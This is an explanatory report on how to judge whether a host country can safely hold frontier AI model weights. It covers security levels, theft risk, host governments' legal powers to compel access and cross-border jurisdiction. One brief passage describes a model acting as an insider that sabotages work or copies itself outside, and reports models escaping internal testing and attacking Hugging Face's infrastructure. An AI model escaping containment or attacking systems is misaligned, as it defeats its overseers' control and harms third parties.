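# Criteria for judging whether a host country can safely hold frontier AI model weights

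## What it means to hold model weights in another country

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They encode almost everything the model can do, so anyone with a complete copy can run the model without its owner. The largest models' weights take up terabytes. Some developers let anyone download their weights ("open weights"). Companies with frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly keep the weights secret.

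These companies increasingly run their secret, or closed, weights in data centres abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the choice of location as a strategic decision and no longer just a commercial one. A data centre abroad is subject to the laws of the host state, while the owner of the weights is based in another country, the home state. The operator, which runs the site day to day, may be a third party. Staff live under the host's government, and the host may have enemies with missiles. Whether a country can safely hold frontier weights depends on how much these conditions add to the dangers the weights already face at home.

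### Why a usable copy has to be there

Weights attract thieves because they cost a great deal to make and very little to run. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which an expert might infer from the weights themselves. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security* that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief also escapes the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to release their models with some care.

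Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. To produce each piece of an answer, the chips multiply numbers that represent the user's text by the model's weights, so the weights must be in the chips' memory in a form they can compute with. Encryption protects the weights on disk and on the way to the site, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them before it can compute. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the machine processes it, reduces this exposure but does not yet eliminate it. A company that wants inference in a country therefore has to put a working copy of the model there.

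A developer could instead keep the weights at home and serve foreign users remotely, which works well enough for many uses. But nearby inference responds faster and saves bandwidth, as Brookings notes, and some foreign governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and large subsidies. Training has much less need to be near users, so developers move it abroad mostly for the energy and subsidies.

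What a site exposes depends on the work done there. An inference-only site holds the finished weights and its users' traffic. A fine-tuning site, where developers train a finished model further for a particular task or customer, also holds the data for that training and produces new versions of the weights. A training site holds partly trained weights, the training data and the code that contains the developer's methods. Thiergart considers such methods even harder to guard than weights, since a valuable one may take up only a couple of lines of code. RAND observes that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

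An inference site holds the whole of the current model, so sending only inference abroad still exposes that model to theft, though the knowledge of how to build the next one can stay at home. Tampering at an inference site affects only the users whom that site serves, whereas a change made during training passes into every later copy. The risk also depends on which version of the model the site holds. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the models that companies use internally, lists among them "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and are used for testing and research. A foreign site that runs inference for the company's own researchers may therefore hold something more dangerous than the public product. Brookings groups inference for research with training, as work that makes a foreign site especially risky.

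### What "safely" covers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest protection of AI systems, sets out three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For weights held in a host country, confidentiality means that nobody copies them, integrity means that nobody alters them, and availability means that the owner can go on using them, move them elsewhere or erase them. This is broader than the usual meaning of availability, because a government that keeps the machines running but forbids the owner to move the weights elsewhere has still taken some control from the owner.

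A site can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a developer keeps its weights encrypted at a foreign site and sends the decryption keys from home each time the machines start. If the host government orders the operator to shut the machines down and lock out the developer's staff during a trade dispute, the developer loses the use of the site even though nobody has copied or changed the weights. (Iranian drones caused this kind of loss when they damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.) If a technician instead secretly copies the weights while the service keeps running, the developer still appears to be in control but has permanently lost the secrecy of the weights.

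The failures also differ in how reversible they are. An outage may end, or the owner may move the work elsewhere. The owner can replace altered weights from a clean copy once somebody notices the alteration. But nobody can recall a stolen copy. Copying also weakens the right to erase, because an owner who deletes every file it knows about still cannot tell whether an unknown one survives. A single incident of copying is therefore more serious than a single incident of either other failure, though loss of control may be more likely. Brookings warns that a host state could use its hold over expensive facilities as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and a company cannot relocate a data centre quickly or cheaply.

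### Who could cause a failure

The host state is the first threat to consider because it can openly order a company to give access, as well as send its intelligence services in secret. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government that has to steal the weights covertly. RAND adds that protection will be "significantly harder" for organisations based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. RAND was referring to the country where a developer is based, but the same difficulty applies to a foreign data centre, where the host controls the police, the power supply and visas.

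A third state may also operate on the host's territory. A friendly host with weak counter-intelligence could be the easiest place for a rival power to reach an American model, even if the host itself wants nothing from it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority. The paper argues that no single company can handle state attackers alone. If that is right, a company needs a government's help, and when the weights are abroad, the host's government is the one on the spot.

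Staff are the third source of danger. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and the experts it consulted broadly agreed that insiders (people who misuse authorised access, willingly or under pressure) are a significant risk. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which mostly threaten the use of a site, although soldiers who capture a building also capture the machines in it. These dangers overlap in practice, since a state that wants the weights may well use an employee to get them.

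Thiergart and colleagues also count the model itself as a possible insider, because it might sabotage work or copy itself to outside systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models escaped internal testing in July 2026 and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But this risk exists wherever the model runs, so most of it is irrelevant to a comparison between countries.

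### The five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Guarded data centres, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
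| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

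SL5 is meant to withstand a much stronger attack than SL4. SL4 addresses standard operations by states that can run more than a hundred of them a year. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the task force behind the draft standard wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

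RAND built the scale largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The list of SL2 measures is therefore fairly settled, while the SL5 list is closer to an informed guess about what would work.

The latest general estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is that the leading developers' security is "broadly equivalent" to SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most of them were between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both estimates are personal judgements, and Thiergart stressed that nobody states the levels publicly.

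Public information about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that SL3 may be a little generous. According to a security blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, whereas RAND's SL3 does cover insiders. Anthropic believes that no frontier developer meets that bar. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of October 2026, Anthropic hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft but declines to assure any specific level of protection against future ones. Physical security is one of the hardest protections to maintain at a foreign site. In the same update, Anthropic adds a goal for the physical security of data centres and acknowledges that its work on prototype isolated environments had not focused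 on matching physical controls.

RAND deliberately limited its security levels to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and they do not cover integrity or availability. A site could therefore reach SL4 in a country whose government might soon close it. The levels also grade a system, so they cannot by themselves show whether a country is a suitable host. A developer brings many of the security measures with it, but they have to work under the host country's conditions.

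### The comparison with keeping weights at home

If the leading developers are at about SL3, a determined state can probably steal their weights even if the weights stay in the home country. Insiders are a risk at home too. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on confidential chip designs. It would be unfair to hold a host country to a standard that the home state does not meet, so an assessment should estimate how much risk hosting the weights abroad adds.

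Some simple arithmetic helps here. Let *h* be the chance that somebody steals the weights from the home sites over some period, and *a* the chance that somebody steals them from the foreign site. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), and the foreign site has added *a*(1 − *h*). Take 10% for both, purely as an illustration. The total is 19%, of which the foreign site contributes 9 points. So a host exactly as secure as home still adds risk, because the home copy remains and the thief now has two places to try. (If the foreign site replaced the home one, the change would be *a* − *h*, here zero.)

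If *h* is raised to 50%, the same foreign site adds only 5 percentage points of risk. Hosting abroad adds less risk when security at home is poor, but that is a bad reason to do it. The added risk grows as developers improve security at their home sites, so a host country that is acceptable for a company at SL3 may no longer be acceptable when the company reaches SL4.

The formula assumes that the risks at the two sites are independent, which is too simple. An attacker who takes over the company's central login system may reach both sites at once, in which case the foreign site adds less risk than the formula gives. The host state's power to compel access from people and companies on its territory is mostly a new risk. A second site can also reduce the risk that the owner loses use of the weights, because it serves as a backup, at least until the company comes to depend on it.

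The public record is little help in estimating *h* or *a*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible if these leaks don't count as thefts.

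No confirmed theft appears to have become public since, though there have been breaches. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an access key. They could use it to send requests to Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights.

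A clean record is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A clean record is evidence against constant, visible leaks, but it gives little indication of whether a capable intelligence service has secretly copied some weights.

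### From one question to five criteria

Brookings argues that asking whether frontier AI infrastructure should ever stand abroad is the wrong question. The one it proposes is which assets and workloads can sit in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. (Export rules on advanced chips already impose some conditions.) The paper, which Google.org helped to fund, leaves the answer to later work in the series. But the form of the question already rules out a single verdict on a country, since the same host might be fit to serve a public model and unfit to train its successor. It also means looking at the host from several sides, and five criteria cover the ways in which a host country can let the weights down:

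1. **Legal powers:** the less the host government can lawfully order an owner, operator or employee to hand over, weaken or keep quiet about, the safer the weights.
2. **Intelligence services:** a host's own services, and foreign services active on its soil, may reach the weights whatever the law allows.
3. **Local staff:** the people with access to the site have to be hard to recruit, plant or threaten, and the developer has to be able to vet them.
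4. **Physical protection:** the site has to withstand intruders and armed attack, and the host has to be able and willing to defend it.
5. **Rule of law:** courts and binding commitments have to restrain the host government even when it badly wants the weights or a hold over their owner.

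## Legal powers of the host government to demand access

A host government's most direct route to model weights is compelled access, which means using its legal powers to make a company hand over data, weaken the data's protection or help officials reach it. Every state has such powers, and legislators wrote most of them with phone calls, messages and criminal evidence in mind rather than model weights. Weights are a company's trade secret, but trade secret law mainly stops competitors and employees from taking a secret improperly, which an official with a valid order is not doing. The wording of each power therefore matters, both what it covers and whom it binds. The company that receives an order may be the operator of the data centre rather than the owner of the weights.

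### Five kinds of power

The most familiar legal power is an order to disclose stored data. In Britain, for example, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets police ask a judge to order the disclosure of material that a company holds in confidence in the course of its business. Weights in an operator's data centre fit that description quite well. But the police must be looking for evidence of a serious offence, so they can obtain weights this way only when the model itself is evidence.

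A government can also order a company to build or keep a means of access, though officials still need a warrant to use it. Laws that allow such orders usually refer to a service and its security, which can include the protections around the weights. The order does harm even if officials never obtain a warrant, because a thief may also be able to use a spare key or maintenance route kept for the government.

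Some states impose a general duty on citizens and firms to assist intelligence work. Because this duty applies whatever data they handle, it easily covers model weights. An intelligence service can get as much help from an engineer with the right login as from the company that employs him.

Secrecy orders forbid the recipient of a demand to tell anyone about it. They do not themselves give access to weights, but they apply to any kind of demand, and an owner who does not know about a demand cannot challenge it in court, change the keys or remove the model.

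Finally, a government may seize property in an emergency. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations for confiscating property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could use this power to take the computers that hold the weights, whether or not the weights themselves legally count as property. But a switched-off computer with encrypted storage is of little use without the keys, so the government would probably also need an order for assistance.

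### Britain: notices backed by warrants

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. The order can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" it has applied to data. A notice must support a type of warrant or authorisation listed in the Act, such as those for intercepting messages or hacking.

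An AI data centre probably falls under this power. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act defines a telecommunications service to include anything that helps to create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and a communication can be "data of any description". The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also provides for equipment interference warrants, which allow hacking to obtain communications, data about equipment and "any other information". These warrants may cover all the equipment in a particular place. Together, these provisions would let an intelligence service copy weights under a warrant and let the home secretary require the operator to maintain the ability to help. This is an inference from the wording, as the Act does not mention AI models and no public ruling has tested the point.

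The home secretary can also give operators in the United Kingdom a national security notice. It requires them to take "such specified steps as the Secretary of State considers necessary" for national security, which may include helping an intelligence service or dealing with an emergency. The main purpose of a notice cannot be something that needs a warrant, so ministers could not use one to copy the weights without a warrant. A notice might still cover supporting steps, such as letting officers into a building.

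The Act includes safeguards. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve either kind of notice before the home secretary gives it. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review to the home secretary's conclusions that the notice is necessary and proportionate, which is narrower than deciding the whole matter afresh. The home secretary must first consult the recipient and consider feasibility and cost, and a notice expires after two years unless the home secretary renews it or adds to it. A recipient can refer a notice back for review and need not comply with the disputed part during the review.

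During the review, the recipient must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist. Moving the decryption keys for the weights out of Britain or withdrawing the model might count as such a change. Contesting the notice could therefore limit an owner's freedom to leave.

These rights also belong to whoever receives the notice. If the operator receives it, the minister has no duty to consult the owner of the weights. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the operator and its staff "must not disclose the existence or contents of the notice" without the minister's permission. Under the same section, a minister may send a capability notice to a company outside Britain, but can enforce it there through the British courts only if it relates to interception or to communications data (records about messages, not their content). The minister can enforce a notice that supports hacking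 warrants only against somebody in the United Kingdom. An owner with no British presence might be able to ignore such a notice, but the operator of a British data centre could not.

### Australia: requests, then orders

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 gives the government three ways to get help from a provider. An agency can make a voluntary technical assistance request, or it can order help that the provider is already able to give. The attorney-general can also order a provider to build a new capability, if the communications minister agrees. The law covers providers of electronic services with at least one user in Australia, and many of their suppliers, so it could cover both an AI company and its data centre operator.

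Australian law lists a wide range of help that a provider may be asked to give, including modifying "any of the characteristics of a service", testing or maintaining technology, and helping to conceal a covert operation, although the provider need not make false statements for that purpose. The list does not restrict the help to users' messages. The foreign intelligence service may request help in the interests of "Australia's national economic wellbeing", which could plausibly cover interest in a valuable foreign model.

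A provider that complies with an agency's voluntary request is not civilly liable for doing so, and neither are its employees. If an operator chose to help an agency access model weights, the owner of the weights might therefore be unable to sue it for breach of contract. The agency must tell the provider that compliance is voluntary, must consider the request reasonable, proportionate and feasible, and must notify an oversight body within seven days. Failure to notify does not invalidate the request.

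The law's best-known safeguard forbids agencies to use compulsory orders to make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into its technology. The law also bars orders to build a new capability for removing encryption. But the ban on systemic weaknesses protects the users of a whole class of technology, so it may not prevent an order to copy one company's weights from one site, which need not weaken anyone else's security. A provider can ask for two assessors, one of them a former senior judge, to examine a proposed order to build a capability, but no sitting judge has to approve it. Agencies still need a warrant for anything that would otherwise require one. Unauthorised disclosure of a request or order can lead to five years in prison.

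### China and India: general duties and broad definitions

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies demand this cooperation. Neither article specifies what data it covers, so an owner cannot cite any wording that excludes model weights. Obstructing intelligence work can lead to up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Under Article 17, officers may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and must pay for their use.

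The law requires intelligence bodies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 19 forbids officers to leak trade secrets. The state could still obtain and hold a copy of the weights without breaking that rule. Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with law" restricts Article 7. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has relied on a legal opinion that Chinese law does not oblige equipment makers to install back doors. Even if that opinion is correct, Article 7 does not provide for a judge to decide whether a demand is lawful, and a company that thought a demand unlawful would have to complain to the authorities.

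India's Information Technology Act is more specific and at least as broad in its coverage of weights. Section 69 allows the central or a state government to order the interception or decryption of "any information generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource". The Act defines information to include data, codes and software, wording that covers weights more plainly than the other three countries' laws do. The government must find the order "necessary or expedient" for one of several purposes, including defence, public order and the investigation of any offence. Anyone in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and refusing can bring up to seven years in prison.

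India's safeguards are in rules the government issued in 2009. A senior home affairs official normally has to approve an order for access in writing, and a committee of senior civil servants reviews it afterwards. The committee can set aside an unlawful order and have the copies destroyed. No judge takes part, although a company can petition India's higher courts. A company has to decrypt only what it encrypted itself or has the keys to, which gives an operator some protection if the owner of the weights keeps the keys elsewhere. The rules also require the people who carry out an order to keep it confidential.

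### The British order to Apple

No publicly known order under any of these laws has sought model weights. The nearest well-documented case is Britain's attempt to keep access to data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys to backups, photos and other files on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read those files even if it receives a valid warrant.

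The UK Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, which draws on court papers, describes an order to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide access under warrant to data from Apple's users worldwide. The public learned of the order only through a leak to the Washington Post in February. Apple soon withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, in Britain.

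Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting in Britain, while Computer Weekly describes the withdrawal as an alternative to complying. Both descriptions are partly true. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to British users' backups and can answer a warrant, but the withdrawal did not open the accounts of users elsewhere.

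Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. The Home Office wanted to keep secret the parties' names, the subject and the fact that a hearing was taking place. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the judges refused and called a hearing wholly in secret "a truly extraordinary step". They published the names and the general subject of the case without confirming that a notice existed.

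The first concession came through diplomacy in August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly described as limited to British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

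The notice to Apple was still officially secret in February 2026, when Britain's information regulator, the ICO, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse a freedom of information request without confirming or denying that it held anything on the notice. The tribunal ended this position on 19 November 2026. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised press briefings about the notice while the Home Office refused to confirm it. The judges allowed the notice's existence to become public but kept its content secret for now.

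The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British users still could not turn on the setting as of 21 November 2026. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline by then.

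The dispute matters for weights partly because it shows that a host's secrecy order can leave much of the home government uninformed, even when the two countries are close allies. Gabbard wrote in February 2025 that she had been unaware of the issue before the press reports. Two members of the US Congress told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in 2026 that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

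Legal review can also come too late to protect weights. In Apple's case, more than two years will have passed between the first notice and a hearing on whether the order is lawful. Apple could protect its position in the meantime by withdrawing a feature, but withdrawing weights would not help their owner once a government had copied them.

The outcome of the case could also affect how companies protect weights. Stanciuc reports that one of Apple's five grounds concerns whether the law allows ministers to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on that point, Britain might be able to object to a data centre designed so that its operator cannot read the weights. A ruling for Apple would make it easier for a company to offer that design in Britain.

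### A legal checklist

The statutes and the Apple case suggest five questions for any prospective host:

1. Does the law limit demands to users' communications and data, or could it cover any information on a computer?
2. Must an independent judge approve a demand before it takes effect?
3. Can the recipient challenge the demand, and may it wait for the result before complying?
4. May the operator tell the owner of the weights?
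5. Can the government compel a foreign owner to act outside the host country, for instance by sending the decryption keys?

The best answer to the first question would be an explicit exclusion for model weights, but none of the four laws contains one. The third and fourth questions depend on each other, because an owner cannot challenge an order it does not know about. An operator could contest the order for the owner, but it would lose less than the owner if the weights were copied, and it needs the host government's goodwill.

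| | Britain | Australia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cover weights? | Probably, through hacking warrants | Probably, through broad forms of help | Yes, no limit on subject matter | Yes, "any information" |
| Prior approval by a judge | Yes | Not for the orders themselves | None in the intelligence law | No, a senior official |
| Challenge | Referral back suspends the duty to comply; tribunal | Assessors for new capabilities; courts | Complaint to the authorities | Committee of officials; higher courts |
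| Telling the owner | Only with the minister's permission | Restricted, with criminal penalties | Duty of secrecy | Duty of confidentiality |
| Reach over foreign firms | Notices can go abroad, with limited enforcement | Services with users in Australia | Any organisation, though enforcement abroad is doubtful | Clearest for computers in India |

The owner's home state may also claim data that its companies hold abroad, as the United States does under its CLOUD Act. A host government's order to the operator achieves less if the encryption keys stay in the home country and the host cannot compel the owner to send them. Even then, the machines need a usable copy of the weights while they run.

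### The OECD's declaration as a benchmark

The closest thing to an international standard is a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. The OECD's members, mostly rich democracies, and the European Union adopted it in December 2022. It sets out seven principles: a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, proper handling of the data, transparency, oversight and redress. Under the declaration, approval requirements should be stricter for more serious intrusions.

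The OECD declaration supports much of the checklist. Under its principles, a host should have public rules, independent oversight and a way to correct abuse. Britain and Australia have endorsed it, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates are not OECD members. An assessor can also ask a government that has not signed whether it follows the principles.

But the declaration covers personal data, and weights are company property. Its redress principle concerns individuals whose data a government has obtained, so an AI company would have to argue by analogy to seek redress. The declaration is not legally binding, does not require governments to let an operator warn the owner of a trade secret, and sets no specific limits on orders to build a means of access or on the seizure of computers in an emergency. A host could meet all seven principles in its treatment of personal data and still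 have a lawful way to copy a model.

### Can statutes rank host countries?

The breadth of a government's legal powers is a poor guide to where weights are safest, because it does not reflect how often the government uses those powers or what happens when a company resists. As the table shows, close democratic allies also have broad powers, and all four countries restrict what an operator may tell the owner. Britain can order companies in advance to maintain access, a more developed power than anything in China's Article 7, so an assessor who looked only at breadth might place Britain near the bottom of the list.

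The Apple case gives some support to the common view that how a government uses its powers, and how courts review that use, matter more than the wording of the law. The tribunal must accept the government's view of a national security risk unless that view is irrational or legally flawed. Even under that deferential test, the judges twice rejected the Home Office's claims of secrecy. Britain also reportedly narrowed its demand under pressure from an ally. A company is much less able to resist an order if the host country lacks independent courts or the company's home government is unwilling to intervene.

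A government's record of using these powers is an incomplete guide because secrecy orders hide some of it, especially where journalists and courts are weak. Britain's dispute with Apple is public because somebody leaked it and a court then refused to keep it secret. A country with no known disputes may be restrained, or it may be better at hiding them. Published counts of orders help a little. Australia reports yearly figures for police use of its 2018 law, but these leave out the security service's use, which matters more for weights.

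The wording of the law also matters more for a data centre than for a single request, because the building may outlast several governments. A power that today's ministers would never use against an ally's AI company remains available to their successors, and the weights may be worth far more by then. A company should therefore read the statutes to find out the worst that could lawfully happen, and use the government's record of using its powers to judge how likely that is.

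Of the five questions, the four countries differ most on whether a judge must approve an order in advance. This safeguard also suits weights best, because it applies before anyone copies them. Britain does best on this point, but its judges review orders with privacy and national security in mind, and the Act does not require them to hear from the model's owner or consider what a stolen copy could do.

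## Which country's law reaches the weights: lessons from disputes over cloud data

A government can use its legal powers only on people and companies within its reach. When a data centre is abroad, the host government and the developer's home government may both have someone they can compel, and so may the operator's home government if the operator comes from a third country. Cloud companies and governments have fought over access to data held abroad since 2013, when American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. These disputes have mostly concerned customers' data, but they show fairly well which arrangements prevent a government from gaining access.

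### Three grounds for claiming authority

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the grounds on which international law lets a state claim authority over a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The host country's claim rests on this principle, and nobody seriously disputes it. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States can give Microsoft orders about a data centre in Dublin. The protective principle lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or other vital interests. A home state might rely on it to prosecute foreigners who steal frontier weights from an overseas site.

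These claims can overlap without cancelling each other. Even a good claim does not guarantee control, which according to Richardson and colleagues depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. An American court can fine a developer over what happens at its site in Frankfurt, but only German police can enter the building. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to see and run the systems. A state whose own technicians run the machines may have easier access to the weights than one with a better legal claim.

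### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often a foreign state could claim authority through the operator. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked its findings by hand and filled gaps with ordinary searches. The projects, some only planned, are in 123 countries and represent about $360 billion of investment. The projects' chip counts are rarely public, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

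Private companies, governments and partnerships between the two accounted for similar numbers of projects. Nearly all the supercomputers were public or partnerships, while ordinary data centres were mostly private. The operators were much less evenly spread:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
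| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

A government that builds data centres at home to escape foreign law often ends up with an American company running them. The study combines its figures with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has some claim over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

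That number is uncertain, partly because over a third of the investment has no known operator. Excluding those projects, the American share is about 75%. Public information on China is also limited, which pushes the estimate up. Foreign operators' share of investment is about 53% in the study, but this includes Chinese firms working in China, and without them it is closer to 49%. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements of May 2025.

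The study's use of "operator" is also too broad for model weights, because it covers both companies that run a building and companies that provide cloud services in it. A landlord who supplies power and cooling to a developer's locked cages has much less access to the weights than a cloud company that manages the machines.

The host country has a territorial claim over every one of the 775 projects, whoever operates them. If an American developer uses an American operator, that operator also has to obey American courts, but this doesn't remove the host's claim.

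### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In 2013, Microsoft received an American warrant for the contents of an MSN email account in a drugs case. It refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that the warrant did not reach them, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The act requires technology companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a warrant, wherever the data is, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*. The Supreme Court declared the case moot that April.

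Since then, companies within reach of American courts have not been able to withhold data just because it is stored abroad. Who holds the data also matters when foreign authorities seek evidence. According to the US Department of Justice, many of the requests they send to Washington have no American connection except that an American company holds the data. Under a similar rule that the EU adopted in 2023, its authorities can order service providers active in the EU to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored.

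The CLOUD Act fits weights awkwardly. It covers the contents of communications and, in the words Bitkower and Orpett quote, "any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber". Weights that a developer stores with a cloud company might count as a customer's data. Weights on the developer's own machines probably don't, though American authorities have other ways to demand a company's own files. The home state also rarely needs to go abroad for weights when the developer has another copy at home. The case matters more for what it implies about third countries. If the operator's home state has a similar rule, it can order the operator to produce whatever the operator controls at a site in another country.

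What an operator must hand over under the CLOUD Act depends on what it controls. The act creates no new duty to be able to decrypt data, so an operator without the keys can hand over only encrypted files.

### *Schrems II* and essential equivalence

EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries that protect it less well. In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement that let companies send such data to the United States. The case began with a complaint about Facebook by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court required the destination country to offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective remedy before an independent court.

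The court upheld the standard contracts that many companies used instead. But a contract between two companies does not bind a government, so the judges required exporters to examine the destination country's law and practice, and to add protections or stop sending data if the contract was not enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, later advised that encryption could be enough for stored data if the keys stayed in Europe. The board could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a foreign cloud company needed the data in readable form to process it. Weights used for inference present much the same problem, at least on ordinary hardware.

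The replacement agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, is still in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations as of November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The EU's General Court upheld the Commission decision behind it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). But the framework's future is uncertain, as Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who lost that case, has appealed to the Court of Justice. He disputes both the safeguards on bulk surveillance and the independence of the American court that hears Europeans' complaints.

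The US Supreme Court created a newer problem when it upheld President Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause. The commission enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European decision had relied on its independence. The European Data Protection Board asked for a review in July 2026. Officials on both sides told Duball's audience of privacy professionals that they saw no threat to the agreement, and the European official added that the ruling mostly concerns the agreement's commercial side, not government access. As of August, Schrems was drafting another challenge.

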